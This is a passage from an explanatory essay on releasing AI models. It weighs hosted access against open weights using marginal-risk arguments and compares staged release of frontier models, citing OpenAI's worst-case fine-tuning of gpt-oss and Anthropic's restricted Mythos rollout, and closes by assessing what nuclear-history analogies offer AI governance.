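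Hosting also lets the developer learn from how people use a model while the model can still be withdrawn. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic switched off its Mythos and Fable models for all users after a government order.

### The case for open release

The example assumes that nobody else has published a similar model. If somebody has, most of the harm may happen whatever the developer does. If publication would add only 50 to the losses instead of 1,000, publishing without any tests would be worth 20 × 0.8 − 50 × 0.2 = 6.

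This is the argument from marginal risk, the extra danger that a release adds to what people can already do. NTIA relied on it in 2024 when it advised against restricting open weights for the time being. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, published in August 2025, tried to measure this extra danger. The company trained its open-weight model gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. Even then, it performed worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was itself below the level that OpenAI classed as high risk. This is much better evidence than a refusal rate, because it measures what a hostile user could do with the weights. But it covers only the training methods that OpenAI tried, and users will have better ones later.

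The abundance of Chinese open-weight models strengthens American developers' argument that releasing their own weights adds little marginal risk. If Meta had kept Muse Spark 1.2 closed, an attacker could have downloaded a stronger model from Moonshot. But this argument cannot justify the first release at a new level of ability. It can also mislead when many developers use it in turn, because each release looks harmless if the model is only slightly more capable than the last public one, yet the total increase may be large.

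Openness has considerable benefits. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), from Thinking Machines Lab, which publishes open-weight models itself, calls safe ones public goods because they let many people work on AI and its safety and inspect the choices made in training. Outside scrutiny matters because a closed developer decides which researchers see its model and how much of it they see. This scrutiny mainly helps improve the next model. It does less to fix the model under study, because the people who most want a dangerous flaw will keep the old copy.

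Open weights also let users run a model without relying on a cloud company. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 816 gigabytes, which fits on two Mac Studio desktops with 512 gigabytes of memory apiece. Meta says the model uses 42 billion parameters for each token, and each machine can read 1.2 terabytes per second, so the two machines could produce at most about 29 tokens per second if they took turns. That is fast enough for a small business, but when users run the model on their own machines, no cloud company is in a position to notice misuse.

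Zuckerberg makes a more political argument, about who controls powerful AI, in *The Future is for Everyone*. He rejects the idea that the only safe path is an extreme concentration of power, and proposes a balance of power as the foundation of safety. Meta has a commercial interest in this view, but the worry is reasonable, because a company that hosts the only capable model can cut off anyone it likes.

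The argument is strongest where one person's AI can protect against another's, as in much of computer security. It is weak for pathogens, because giving everyone the means to make one does not protect people from one. Zuckerberg accepted limits in July 2025, when he wrote that Meta must be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Fortune, 2025). In September 2026 the company would not say whether it would publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.3, according to *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026).

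### Releasing a model in stages

Developers can widen access to a model in stages. They can give it first to the people who are likely to use it for defence, then, with safeguards, to paying customers, and publish the weights last or never.

Anthropic did the first two with a model it considered unusually good at hacking. In April 2026 it restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, which used it to secure their software in a programme called Project Glasswing. On June 9 it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. Fable 5's safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026).

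The precaution seems to have been justified, though its benefit is harder to judge. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. The chosen defenders had about two months before the public got a comparable model with safeguards, and longer before anyone could download one without safeguards.

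Defenders have to finish their work in that time, including getting users to install the fixes. Staged access also favours organisations that the developer knows. A large software company is an obvious candidate for access, while a small hospital has to rely on its suppliers being included. Critics of the nuclear regime have long complained about a similar division between a privileged group of states and the rest.

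Throughout, the weights stay on the developer's servers, so partners can use the model without receiving a copy they might lose. The arrangement still fails if someone steals the weights in the first month.

Thinking Machines Lab proposes staged release as a route to open weights. It would ask whether the model is safe and whether the world is ready for it, then choose the most open option that the evidence supports. The second question is useful because the same model can become safer to publish as defences improve. But readiness is hard to judge for harms that lack a good defence, and a company that wants to publish has a reason to overestimate it.

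### What an imperfect analogy is good for

In the 43 works in the review, scholars often use the nuclear case for purposes that do not require the two technologies to be alike. Many nuclear practices fail or need changes when applied to weights, but Hatz thinks critics who dismiss the comparison for this reason misunderstand how scholars use it.

Nuclear history supplies concepts, such as deterrence and verification, that help people describe where AI differs. It also offers warnings. The Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, which suggests that an AI treaty that locks in one country's lead will look unfair to its rivals. Finally, the history widens the range of policies that people will discuss. Governments seriously considered international ownership of uranium in 1946, so a proposal for international control of chips at least has a precedent.

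The warnings are the most valuable of these, because knowing why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is useful in itself. The wider range of options is a more doubtful benefit, since an idea that governments once took seriously may still be a bad one, and the 1946 plan failed.

Hatz's evidence is also skewed, because the review covers only works that draw lessons for AI from a nuclear case and leaves out those that discuss the analogy without examining a case closely. Most scholars who thought the comparison useless would not have written a paper that qualified, so the review is good evidence of how people use the analogy but weaker evidence that using it leads to better policy. Some of the scholars it covers also acknowledge that there is only one nuclear history, and that nobody can rerun it to see which decisions mattered.

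Hatz also warns that which part of nuclear history is most relevant to AI may change faster than researchers can study it. Early papers often compared AI with nuclear physics before the first bomb, when scientists were still arguing about whether to publish. By the end of 2026 anyone could download a model with a trillion parameters. A closer precedent now may be the years after 1960, when the US government was trying to classify centrifuge research that had already spread.
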